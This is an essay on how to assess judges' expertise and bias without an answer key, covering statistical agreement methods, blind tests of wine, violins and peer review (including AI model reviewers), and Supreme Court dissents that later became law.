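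A less extreme shared error causes a similar problem. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all trained at one school, whose doctrine gives the wrong answer to 30 of the 100 questions. They follow the doctrine except for occasional slips, which are equally likely whether the doctrine's answer is right or wrong. Dora never went to the school and knows every correct answer.

| Judge | Matches the doctrine | Estimated competence | Actually right |
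|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 0.8 | 66% |
| Ben | 85% | 0.7 | 64% |
| Cara | 80% | 0.6 | 62% |
| Dora | 70% | 0.4 | 100% |

Ann, Ben and Cara agree with one another as often as before, so their scores are the same as if the doctrine had been true. The method has measured how well each of them learned the doctrine, and Dora comes last even though she makes no mistakes.

Checking for a single factor doesn't help either. Dora and Ann agree on 66 questions, for a corrected agreement of 0.32, which is exactly what a single factor predicts (0.8 × 0.4). Dora's agreements with Ben and Cara fit just as well. If we added several judges from a rival school, the data would probably stop fitting, and we'd learn that the panel contained two bodies of opinion, but not which was closer to the truth.

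### Judges who err in one direction

Cultural consensus theory gives each judge one number, which is too crude for someone who errs mostly on one side. In "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm" (1979), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a method that estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer. Their example was a group of anesthetists assessing whether patients were fit for surgery. The *Dawid-Skene method* works roughly like this:

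1. Treat the majority's answer on each case as provisionally correct.
2. Use those answers to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the answers again, weighting each judge's verdicts by her error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose several immigration judges read the same asylum files, and the method finds that one of them grants 95 percent of the valid claims but also 50 percent of the invalid ones. If she grants a claim, the odds that it is valid rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. If she refuses one, the odds that it is invalid rise by a factor of 0.50/0.05 = 10. A simple vote count would give her grants and refusals equal weight.

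Dawid and Skene do without ground truth by assuming that each case has a hidden correct answer and that the judges' mistakes are unrelated once that answer is fixed. If most judges refuse valid claims from people who seem too calm, the method will start from those refusals and rate a judge who grants the claims as too generous.

### Discrimination and consistency

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau avoided relying on other judges at all. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), they argued that an expert must respond differently to different things and similarly to similar things. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index*, which also honors the statistician William Cochran, combines the two:

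CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

For numerical scores, discrimination is usually the variance between a judge's scores for different items (the "mean square between"), and inconsistency is the variance between her repeated scores for the same item (the "mean square within"). Suppose two tasters each score three wines twice. The first gives them 80 and 82, 88 and 90, and 96 and 98, so her index is 128/2 = 64. The second gives them 86 and 90, 88 and 92, and 90 and 94, so his index is 8/8 = 1, about what random scores would produce. A judge who gives every wine a silver medal doesn't get a high index either, because her discrimination is zero.

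Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve golfers putted toward a target. People's rankings on the index correlated with their rankings by accuracy at 0.46 in arithmetic and 0.68 in golf. Ranking them by how close they came to the group's average response matched accuracy well in both tasks. So agreement with the group was a good guide to accuracy where most people had some idea of what they were doing.

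Results from aviation are less encouraging. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the expertise index did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. Either the index failed to measure what the pilots knew, or flying had taught them less about weather than expected.

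The index treats whatever a judge responds to as relevant, so the taster who marks down screw caps could score very well. Weiss and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, and the few who know this also know that most people don't. To use that second piece of knowledge, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

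Suppose 60 percent of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were not, and 90 percent would if it were. People know these two figures but aren't sure whether it is the capital, so they predict that a share in between, perhaps 75 percent, will say yes. Only 60 percent actually do. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and it is correct even though most people rejected it.

In one of the tests, twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and twenty MIT graduate students estimated the market prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. They also predicted how many people in their own group would price each work above $30,000. Both groups guessed too low. For a work worth $100,000, an individual professional had about a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10 percent of the time.

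The vote did worse than the individuals because everybody knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared fact twenty times. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer corrected for this. In effect, it lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from a half to about a quarter. Across 490 questions on several subjects, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting.

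Prelec and colleagues hope to use the rule for questions that nobody can check, including artistic merit and legal disputes. The rule needs no answer key, but it assumes that people have a fairly good idea of how others would answer if each possible answer were true. That is plausible for state capitals. If 30 percent of critics call a novel a masterpiece when the critics had predicted that only 20 percent would, the novel may be a masterpiece, or the critics may have misjudged one another's tastes. The art test doesn't settle this because it asked about market prices, which can be looked up, rather than artistic merit.

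### Do followers add anything?

Goldman argued that a guru's followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own testimony if they would believe him whether or not he was right. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that the general principle behind this claim is false, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

A follower's agreement can add evidence if the follower is good at choosing a guru. Suppose half of the doctors in a town are good and are right 90 percent of the time, and the others are right 60 percent of the time. Yusuf, a patient, can't diagnose anything, but he has some sense of which doctors are good. He trusts a good doctor 80 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time. A doctor you know nothing about says that a lump is harmless. If it was as likely to be harmful as harmless beforehand, the odds are now 3 to 1 that it is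 harmless. You then learn that Yusuf trusts her. His trust is some evidence that she is one of the good doctors, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, even though he has never examined the lump.

This is consistent with Goldman's calculation, and it shows that someone who accepts another person's word may still be indirectly sensitive to the truth. But such followers can add only so much. At best, a thousand of them could convince you that the doctor is good, and a good doctor's word is worth 9 to 1. Yusuf also presumably learned whom to trust by seeing which patients recovered. In a field without an answer key, followers may choose experts by reputation, and then their number reflects only how famous the expert is.

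Jennifer Lackey, in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013), challenged anyone who counts only independent believers to say what kind of independence they mean. Almost everyone relies on others for some of their beliefs, including a scientist who accepts a colleague's result but is ready to reject it at any sign of error.

In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett proposed asking how predictable the agreement was. If we could have been certain in advance that two thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of their beliefs would be alone. This applies to the guru's followers, and also to two accountants who have never met but run the same software on the same figures. Lackey's scientist might well have rejected the result, so her agreement still counts as further evidence.

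The test can apply even when both thinkers are good. If two accountants are both certain to be right, asking the second is also a waste of time. To use the test, we have to estimate how likely people were to disagree, which outsiders may find difficult. A related debate is about whether disagreement among philosophers should make us skeptical of all their views, or whether we can trust the majority. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, which draws on jury theorems, neither side had given quantitative estimates of how much harm dependence does.

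### When unanimity is suspicious

Sometimes a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a divided one. This is true of the eleven judges described above, who follow a treatise in half of their cases. When they judge independently, they all agree in fewer than four cases out of a thousand. A unanimous vote therefore almost always means that they followed the treatise, and it is right only about 60 percent of the time. A vote of nine to two can happen only when they judge independently, and the majority is then right about 94 percent of the time.

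Adding judges can even reduce our confidence in a unanimous verdict. With the same habits, a unanimous panel of three is right about 64 percent of the time, but a unanimous panel of eleven is right no more often than a single judge.

"Too Good to Be True" (2016), by the engineer Lachlan Gunn and his colleagues, found a similar effect when witnesses identify a suspect in a police line-up. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of identical answers is unlikely unless something is biasing them. If there is even a small chance that the line-up is biased, then beyond a certain number each additional identification makes the suspect's guilt less probable. The paper compares this with a Talmudic rule that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

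Unanimous agreement is a reason to suspect collusion only on questions where independent judges would sometimes differ. If eleven tasters agree that a glass contains vinegar, their agreement is no reason for suspicion.

### When agreement counts

Agreement is evidence only if the judges do better than chance on the kind of question they are answering. One way to test this is to mix in cases with known answers, but these must include some where a common shortcut fails. A tasting panel might taste an excellent cheap wine from a light bottle, or a law panel might judge a case where settled law goes against the sympathetic party. Easy cases, where the shortcut works, would not have distinguished Ann's school from a better one.

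The judges' mistakes should also have different sources. Suppose each of two schools is right about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. When a thousand faithful followers of one school agree, they are right 70 percent of the time. When just two judges agree, one faithful follower from each school, they are right about 84 percent of the time (0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)). An organizer with room for only a few judges should therefore look for different teachers and traditions before looking for more people. The same applies to panels of AI models, which may share training data.

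Judges should record their verdicts before they talk. Discussion may well improve each judge's verdict by giving her evidence that only a colleague had, but it also makes everyone rely on the same evidence. An outsider can compare the votes from before and after the discussion to see how much of the final agreement was there at the start. She should also ask who changed sides and why. A judge's change of vote gives us some reason to trust the result if a colleague pointed out a precedent she had missed, but not if she gave way because the colleague was senior.

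## Experiments that hide the source: labels, names and prestige

Tasters who score in separate rooms can still make the same mistake if they have all seen the price. *Blinding* removes such influences by hiding an item's name, price, origin or reputation from the people who judge it.

Researchers use blinding to answer two questions. The first is how much a label sways judges, which they measure by keeping the item fixed and changing the label. If one randomly chosen group gives a wine 85 points when told it costs $90, and another gives the same wine 78 when told it costs $10, the higher price added seven points. The second is whether a reputation rests on anything judges can taste or hear, which they test by hiding the labels on famous and obscure items and checking whether the famous ones still score higher.

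### Wine without its price

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports on 17 tastings in the United States, where 506 volunteers rated 523 wines that cost from $1.65 to $150. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its color. On average, the volunteers liked the more expensive wines slightly less. When one wine costs ten times as much as another, its predicted score on a 100-point scale is about four points lower among ordinary drinkers, but about seven points higher among people with some wine training.

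The trained tasters' preference for expensive wine was only weakly significant. If it is real, they may have noticed something that other people missed, or their training may have taught them to like the styles that cost more. Goldstein and colleagues left this open. Either way, their results give ordinary drinkers little reason to choose wine by price for guests who can't see the bottle.

In a 2008 experiment, Hilke Plassmann and her colleagues gave people the same wine twice with different prices and scanned their brains as they drank. According to Goldstein and colleagues, people reported more pleasure at the higher price, and the scans were consistent with those reports. So the price may change the experience itself, as well as what people are willing to say about it.

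In a 2006 experiment, Leonard Lee and his colleagues added vinegar to beer and told some drinkers before they tasted it and others after tasting but before rating it. Drinkers who knew beforehand gave significantly lower ratings. If the news had only affected how people judged a taste they had already had, its timing shouldn't have mattered, so the news seems to have changed the taste itself. This makes it harder to say what mistake a taster makes when a high price improves the taste of her wine. She is right about her own pleasure, but she may be wrong to tell a friend that the wine is delicious if the friend will drink it without knowing the price.

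Ashton (2014), in *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey*, compared red wines from New Jersey and California. When tasters knew only the color, neither wine club members nor experienced professionals enjoyed one state's wines more than the other's. Ashton then told another group that some of the wines were from New Jersey, without saying which. Tasters who believed a wine was from New Jersey enjoyed it less than tasters who believed the same wine was Californian, regardless of where it came from.

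Bodington (2023) writes in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* that these tasters were told the wrong state, but according to Ashton's abstract they had to guess the state. That weakens the result. Some tasters may have disliked a wine because they thought it was from New Jersey, and others may have decided it was from New Jersey because they disliked it. Assigning the labels at random would have distinguished these two explanations.

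### Famous names behind a screen

The most famous blind wine tasting took place in Paris in May 1976. Steven Spurrier, a British wine merchant, asked nine French experts to score four red Bordeaux and six California Cabernets out of 20, along with a similar set of white wines. A Californian wine came first in both contests. While tasting the whites, the restaurateur Raymond Oliver exclaimed that he was back in France, having mistaken a Napa Valley Chardonnay for a French wine.

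Among the reds, Stag's Leap, from California, beat Château Mouton Rothschild by 127.5 total points to 126, so Mouton would have won if one judge had given Stag's Leap two points fewer. The judges' scores for Stag's Leap ranged from 10 to 16.5. A judge who spreads her scores widely has more influence on an average than one who bunches them, so in 1999 the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Richard Quandt reanalyzed the reds by converting each judge's scores to ranks. Stag's Leap still came first. But the Bordeaux did better as a group. They averaged about 13 points and the Californian reds about 11, if we include the scores of Spurrier and his colleague Patricia Gallagher, which he had left out of the official result.

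The judges scored the wines one at a time, so the order may have affected their scores. Bodington confirmed with Spurrier that nobody has ever disclosed that order. The tasting is therefore poor evidence that California made the best red, but much better evidence against the belief, common in France at the time, that no Californian wine could compare with a great Bordeaux.

Violinists have made similar claims for Antonio Stradivari's violins, which are supposed to carry better in a large hall than new ones. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, tested this with 55 experienced listeners near Paris and 82 members of the public in New York. Soloists wearing modified welders' goggles stood behind a screen and played three new violins and three Stradivaris in pairs. Listeners in both cities thought the new violins carried better. The New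 York listeners were also asked which they preferred, and they favored the new ones. In another part of the Paris test, seven soloists played their own violins and listeners guessed whether each was old or new. They were right only 45 percent of the time.

Players don't seem to do any better. In an earlier blind test, ten soloists chose an instrument to replace their own on an upcoming tour. Six chose a new violin and four chose an old one, according to the news report *Ditch the Stradivarius?* (2017). The report also notes that one of the researchers worked for a violin-making studio and another for a string manufacturer.

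Blinding stopped the listeners from favoring either side, but the choice of violins was still unfair. For the New York experiment, the researchers used blind trials to pick the best three of 15 new violins, while two of the three Stradivaris were the only others they could borrow. So the best old violins may still be better than the best new ones. But if Stradivari's instruments were as far ahead as their reputation suggests, even an average one should have done better.

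I. A. Richards tried something similar with poems at Cambridge in the 1920s. He handed out poems without their authors' names, mostly to students of English, and asked for written comments. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), he reported their comments on thirteen of the poems. Many students disliked a sonnet by John Donne and poems by Gerard Manley Hopkins and D. H. Lawrence, while some now-forgotten verse did well.

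Richards concluded from the students' comments that they had read badly, though their low marks could also suggest that people admire Donne because of his name. Many of the students had failed to work out the plain sense of the words, and others had reacted to a private memory or to a rule they had learned about what poems should be like. Other people can demonstrate a misreading of plain sense by pointing to the lines, so these misreadings help explain some of the low marks without assuming that Donne is good. But Richards had no comparison group that saw the names, so he couldn't say how much better the students would have read, or pretended to read, if they had known whose sonnet it was.

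### Published papers under new names

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported an experiment on twelve psychology journals whose reviewers could see authors' names. They took one article from each journal, all by researchers at prestigious departments, and resubmitted it to the same journal 18 to 32 months after publication. They used invented names and institutions, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. Editors or reviewers recognized three articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

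Critics objected that there was no control group. Peters and Ceci hadn't resubmitted any articles under prestigious names, so they couldn't tell prejudice against unknown authors from ordinary inconsistency. The journals rejected about 80 percent of submissions, so if they had chosen at random, there would have been a 44 percent chance that they rejected at least eight of the nine articles. If they had been as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, each of which rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, the chance would have been only 2 percent. Journal reviewers' consistency is probably somewhere in between. The articles were also about two years out of date, although that doesn't explain why reviewers complained about the methods.

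*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) included the missing control. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had written a finance paper together. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitations named neither author, and the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither.

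| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also made the reviewers' answers to all six narrower questions more favorable, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A Nobel Prize does not seem to be evidence about the quality of a paper's figures and tables.

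The disadvantage for the unknown author may be smaller in practice. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were more lenient than those who accepted an anonymous one. The version with his name then did not do significantly worse than the anonymous version, though Smith's advantage remained.

This experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast between authors (54,000 citations against 42), so it doesn't tell us what an ordinary professor gains from working at a good university. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the status of the author's country and university. Neither made much difference. Experiments on real submissions are rare, partly because journals usually forbid submitting the same paper to two places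 at once, as *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* points out.

Some researchers have therefore looked for natural comparisons. The machine-learning conference ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online first, where a reviewer can find them. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 18,000 submissions to the 2026 conference. Papers from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings whether or not they had appeared online, presumably in part because they were better. But the gap between the most and least prestigious institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points wider, on a ten-point scale, for papers that had appeared online. This effect is small and mostly concerns borderline papers. It may not be due to the names, since authors choose whether to post early and those who do may differ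 in other ways.

### The orchestra's screen

Many American orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s, and the share of women among their players rose. In a 2000 article, the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used audition records to test whether the screens caused the increase. They reported that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent, and her chance of winning the final round several times over.

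A simple comparison of success rates suggests that screens hurt women, who did worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse thought this was because the screen had encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players. They therefore compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. This approach is sensible, but too few musicians had auditioned both ways to give precise estimates. In semifinal rounds, the screen still seemed to hurt women.

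In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the estimates were too uncertain to support the famous numbers. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged in their abstract that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that one effect consistently went the other way, but most people who quoted the 50 percent figure left that out. The critics seem right about the size of the effect. But they did not show that committees were fair without a screen, and an orchestra that wants the best-sounding player has little reason to see the candidates before hearing them.

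### Prestige and AI reviewers

An AI model can assess the same paper afresh under different names if each request starts without memory of the last, which a human reviewer can't do. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assess ten papers tens of thousands of times under invented names from four universities. The model scored papers attributed to two little-known state universities lower than papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford, by about 1 percent when it acted as editor and 0.6 percent when it acted as reviewer.

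Newer models show the effect too. Zhao and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, review 600 of the ICLR papers. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations instead of a less established one. Hiding the preference may be easier than removing it. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that "soft" scores, which reflect how likely a model was to give each possible rating, favored prestigious institutions even when the model's final ratings looked neutral.

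*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no such bias. Two open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) reviewed 165 ICLR papers, and one gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with none. However, both models scored nearly everything between 7 and 8, including papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 on average, and they caught only 12 percent of the errors that Alharbi had planted. Affiliations may have made little difference because the models hardly responded to the papers at all.

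### Is the name part of the work?

Some philosophers of art reject the assumption, made so far in this section, that the name is a distraction from the thing being judged. They think that who made a work, when and how are part of what the work is.

In 1979 Denis Dutton described a man who is dazzled by a recording of Liszt's piano studies until a friend tells him that the pianist played slowly and the engineers sped up the tape. The sound hasn't changed, but the man was admiring an achievement that never took place. Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) describes an imaginary society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which all have the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall in different ways. People there would see Picasso's flat picture as a guernica and might find it cold and lifeless, where we find it violent. If Walton is right, a critic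 needs to know what kind of thing she is looking at to see it properly, so hiding its history could make her judgment worse.

The objection works well against Richards's method. A reader who doesn't know that a poem is from the seventeenth century may take a word in its modern sense, or dismiss as stale an image that was new at the time. The objection is much weaker against the wine and violin tests, which tested flavor and sound. A collector may have excellent reasons to prefer a Stradivari, but those reasons don't change how it sounds to an audience.

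An organizer should hide whatever could only serve as a shortcut and show whatever a judge needs to answer the question. An immigration judge has to know which country an applicant fled, but not how famous the applicant's lawyer is. Richards could have given his students the date of each poem without its author. It isn't always obvious what to hide. Bodington notes that the scoring forms at the California State Fair list each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and sugar, and thinks it debatable whether that counts as blind. Knowing the grape probably helps a judge compare a wine with others of its kind, but she can also use it to guess which wines usually win.

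Scientific papers raise a harder version of the problem, because an author's record may be real evidence about things a reviewer can't check, such as how carefully the author collected the data. One simple way to combine the two is

estimate = w · (her reading of the paper) + (1 − w) · (average quality of the author's earlier papers),

where w is higher the more she trusts her own reading. If she would give the paper 5 out of 10, the author's earlier papers average 8, and w is 0.6, her estimate should be 6.2. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carries no information in their experiment because the text is identical under every name. That proves that the text didn't cause the difference in scores. It doesn't prove that a reader who is unsure about the text should ignore who wrote it.

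A better argument for anonymity is that it keeps the author's record from being counted several times. If three reviewers each raise their scores because of that record, and the editor also considers it, it has counted four times. Reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper give the editor three assessments that don't depend on the name. She can then look up the author's record and count it once, or ignore it if the journal wants to give newcomers an equal chance.

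### Bias without an answer key

A blind test needs material whose source judges can't work out. Howell and colleagues had to rewrite titles and abstracts because GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers, and human reviewers often recognize a colleague's topic or style. Organizers should ask judges afterwards to guess the source and check whether they do better than chance. To measure a label's influence, organizers should also assign labels at random and use enough items that the result doesn't depend on one odd manuscript or badly adjusted violin. Where context matters, a judge can record one verdict before learning the source and another afterwards, and explain any change.

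A sound test can reveal a bias without any ground truth. In the Nobel experiment, the groups of reviewers were comparable, and their rejection rates under the two names differed by 42 percentage points. By Fischman's reasoning about asylum judges, at least 42 percent of such reviewers would have made a different decision about rejecting the paper if it had carried the other name.

But the experiment doesn't show whether the paper deserved rejection. The 48 percent of reviewers who rejected the anonymous version may have been too harsh, and the reviewers swayed by Smith's name may have reached the right verdict for a bad reason. The same is true of the eight articles that journals rejected in Peters and Ceci's study. One set of reviewers had accepted the methods and another found serious flaws in them, and the only way to learn which was right is to check the methods.

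## Dissenting opinions that later became law

Courts sometimes reject their own earlier decisions, often many decades later, and lawyers then tend to praise the judge who originally dissented. They reason that if later judges agree with her, she must have had more insight than the colleagues who outvoted her. The best-known example is John Marshall Harlan, the only U.S. Supreme Court justice to vote against racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896).

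### Harlan's record

Louisiana required railroads to put black and white passengers in separate but equal cars. Homer Plessy, whom the state counted as black, challenged the law by sitting in a white car, and lost seven to one. The majority thought that if black people took separation as a mark of inferiority, that was their own interpretation. Harlan replied in dissent that everyone knew the law was meant to keep black passengers away from white ones. "Our Constitution is color-blind," he wrote. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court unanimously held that separate public schools are unequal, and segregation on buses and trains soon became unlawful too.

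Some of what Harlan wrote can be checked against later events, without relying on a later court's ruling. He predicted that the decision would encourage further attacks on black citizens' rights, while the majority trusted judges to strike down unreasonable laws. Over the next two decades, southern states and cities segregated streetcars, parks and much else. They might have done so without the decision, but Harlan had understood the danger better than his colleagues.

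Harlan's admirers usually leave out a passage about Chinese people in his Plessy dissent. He called them "a race so different from our own" that the country did not let them become citizens. He complained that a Chinese man could ride with white passengers in Louisiana, while black citizens who had perhaps risked their lives for the Union could not. He may only have been pointing out the law's absurdity, but the complaint is most persuasive to readers who think the Chinese passenger had less right to be there. Two years later, Harlan joined a dissent arguing that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was not a citizen.

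The Court has never accepted that view, and it hasn't accepted several of Harlan's other dissents either:

| Case | Harlan's position in dissent | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) | The amendments passed after the Civil War let Congress ban racial discrimination by inns and theaters | In 1964 the Court upheld a similar ban, but under Congress's power over interstate commerce |
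| *Hurtado v. California* (1884) | States may not try someone for murder without a grand jury | The Court still disagrees |
| *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) | States may not segregate railroad cars | The Court came to agree in the 1950s |
| *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898) | Birth in the United States did not make the son of Chinese parents a citizen | The Court still disagrees |
| *Twining v. New Jersey* (1908) | States must respect the right not to incriminate oneself | The Court agreed in 1964 |
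| *Standard Oil v. United States* (1911) | Antitrust law forbids every restraint of trade, including reasonable ones | The Court still disagrees |

These six cases are not a random sample, so we can't estimate Harlan's success rate from them, but they do show why one famous success doesn't prove that a judge had foresight. *Plessy* is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Almost everyone today thinks Harlan was right because segregation was unjust, not because nine justices ruled against it in 1954, and would still think so if the Court had never changed its mind.

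### How often dissents succeed

The political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson studied 5,795 Supreme Court dissents written from 1937 to 2014. Later majority opinions cited 923 of them (about 16 percent) at least once in a neutral or positive way, according to *Academic highlight*, SCOTUSblog's 2018 summary of their work.

Citing a dissent falls far short of adopting it, since a majority may cite it for a minor point and reject its conclusion. A court can also adopt a dissenter's position without citing the dissent, as in *Brown*, which did not cite Harlan's.

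Hinkle and Nelson found that dissents with more negative-emotion words, and more words that are rare in Supreme Court opinions, were more likely to influence later majorities. Positive-emotion words made no significant difference. The researchers argue that negative and rare words make a dissent easier to remember, and that judges can't use a dissent they have forgotten. If so, a vivid phrase may give one dissent a better chance of success than another with equally good arguments.

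Their example is Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent in a 1983 abortion case, which used 55 negative-emotion words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. These are totals, so long dissents tend to score high on both. O'Connor proposed that courts ask whether a restriction places an "undue burden" on women seeking abortions, and the Court adopted this test in 1992. In 2022 it abandoned the test and held that the Constitution doesn't protect abortion, so anyone who had credited O'Connor with foresight in 1992 would have had to reconsider.

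Overruling is a stricter measure than citation, and much rarer. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* reports that 21 of the 1,471 rulings from the 2005 to 2024 terms, or 1.4 percent, overturned a precedent. Since 1789, 236 of 29,202 rulings have done so, or 0.8 percent. On average, the overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years.

These percentages are shares of all new rulings, and some overturned decisions had no dissent, so the figures don't show how often dissents become law. The Court may also adopt a dissenter's view gradually, without openly overruling a precedent, or Congress may adopt it by statute, as it did in 2009 after Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in an equal-pay case. Nobody seems to have a good count of full adoptions, but they are probably far rarer than friendly citations.

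### Scalia's lone dissent

In 1978, after the Watergate scandal, Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials, and protected them from being fired without good cause. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power, a view known as the unitary executive theory.

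Thirty-eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court came close to his position in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which it had unanimously upheld the same restriction.

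Chief Justice Roberts cited Scalia's *Morrison* dissent twice in his majority opinion. He first quoted Scalia's remark that the *Morrison* majority had swept *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles." He later cited the dissent alongside the *Morrison* majority to show that the FTC had exercised executive power even in 1935. He did not quote Scalia's sentence about "all" of the executive power. For the broader principle, he relied mainly on the founders, the First Congress and *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which Chief Justice Taft defended the president's power to remove officials.

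Roberts also did not overrule *Morrison*, so the Court has still not accepted Scalia's conclusion about independent counsels. Chemerinsky (2026) wrote in *A President Unbound* that the decision "effectively overruled" *Morrison*. That may turn out to be true, but Roberts's opinion leaves open how far its rule extends.

### Was Scalia vindicated?

Scalia's supporters can say that he understood the Constitution first and other judges gradually caught up. The *Morrison* majority had admitted that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, which undermined the reasoning of *Humphrey's*. *Trump, Scalia, and the Unitary Executive* (Root, 2026) describes how the dissent gained influence on the legal right. Clarence Thomas cited the dissent repeatedly in a 2020 opinion that Neil Gorsuch joined, and the government did the same in its main brief against Slaughter. By the day of the ruling, the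 Daily Signal commentary *Trump v. Slaughter* (Smith, 2026) could call *Humphrey's* "long-discredited."

Scalia had also warned that an independent counsel with a single target might pursue it without proportion. Many people in both parties came to agree after long investigations of Republican and Democratic administrations, and Congress let the law expire in 1999. Like Harlan's prediction, this is some evidence of practical foresight, though a law can be unwise without being unconstitutional. Elena Kagan, a Democratic appointee, has called Scalia's opinion one of the greatest dissents ever written, but she voted for Slaughter.

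The other explanation is that the Court got new members. None of the justices who decided *Morrison* were still on the Court in 2026. Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the *Slaughter* majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed all three dissenters. Chemerinsky traces the unitary executive theory to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including Roberts and Samuel Alito, who both joined the Court in the 2000s. Alito's support for the theory was a main reason senators gave for opposing him in 2006. On this account, presidents appointed people who already agreed with Scalia, and his dissent may not have persuaded any of them.

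The two explanations are compatible. William Rehnquist, who wrote the *Morrison* opinion, was a staunch conservative, so replacing liberals with conservatives doesn't fully explain the change. Conservative lawyers must have changed their minds too, and Scalia's arguments may have helped persuade them. But if a political movement adopts a theory and then selects judges who accept it, the judges' six votes are not six independent assessments of the theory.

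The Court's changes of position are another reason for caution. Three justices, including Louis Brandeis, dissented from Taft's opinion in *Myers*. Nine years later, the justices in *Humphrey's* unanimously rejected much of Taft's reasoning, although four of them had joined his opinion. The Court has now returned to Taft's view. Which judge looks better has changed over time, as it has with Earl and Gray in *Riggs*.

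### What adoption is evidence of

As with Goldman's experts, we can express the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio:

P(later adoption | the dissent was right) / P(later adoption | the dissent was wrong).

A dissent's later adoption is evidence of foresight only if the Court is more likely to adopt a correct dissent than a mistaken one.

Suppose 30 percent of dissents are right, and the Court eventually adopts 6 percent of the right ones and 2 percent of the wrong ones. A right dissent is then three times as likely to be adopted as a wrong one. Before we know whether the Court adopted a dissent, the odds that it was right are 3 to 7. If we learn that the Court adopted it, the odds rise to 9 to 7, a probability of about 56 percent.

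Suppose presidents also appoint justices who will adopt certain dissents whatever their merits, and this adds four percentage points to both rates. The Court then adopts 10 percent of the right dissents and 6 percent of the wrong ones. The ratio falls to about 1.7, and there is only a 42 percent chance that an adopted dissent was right.

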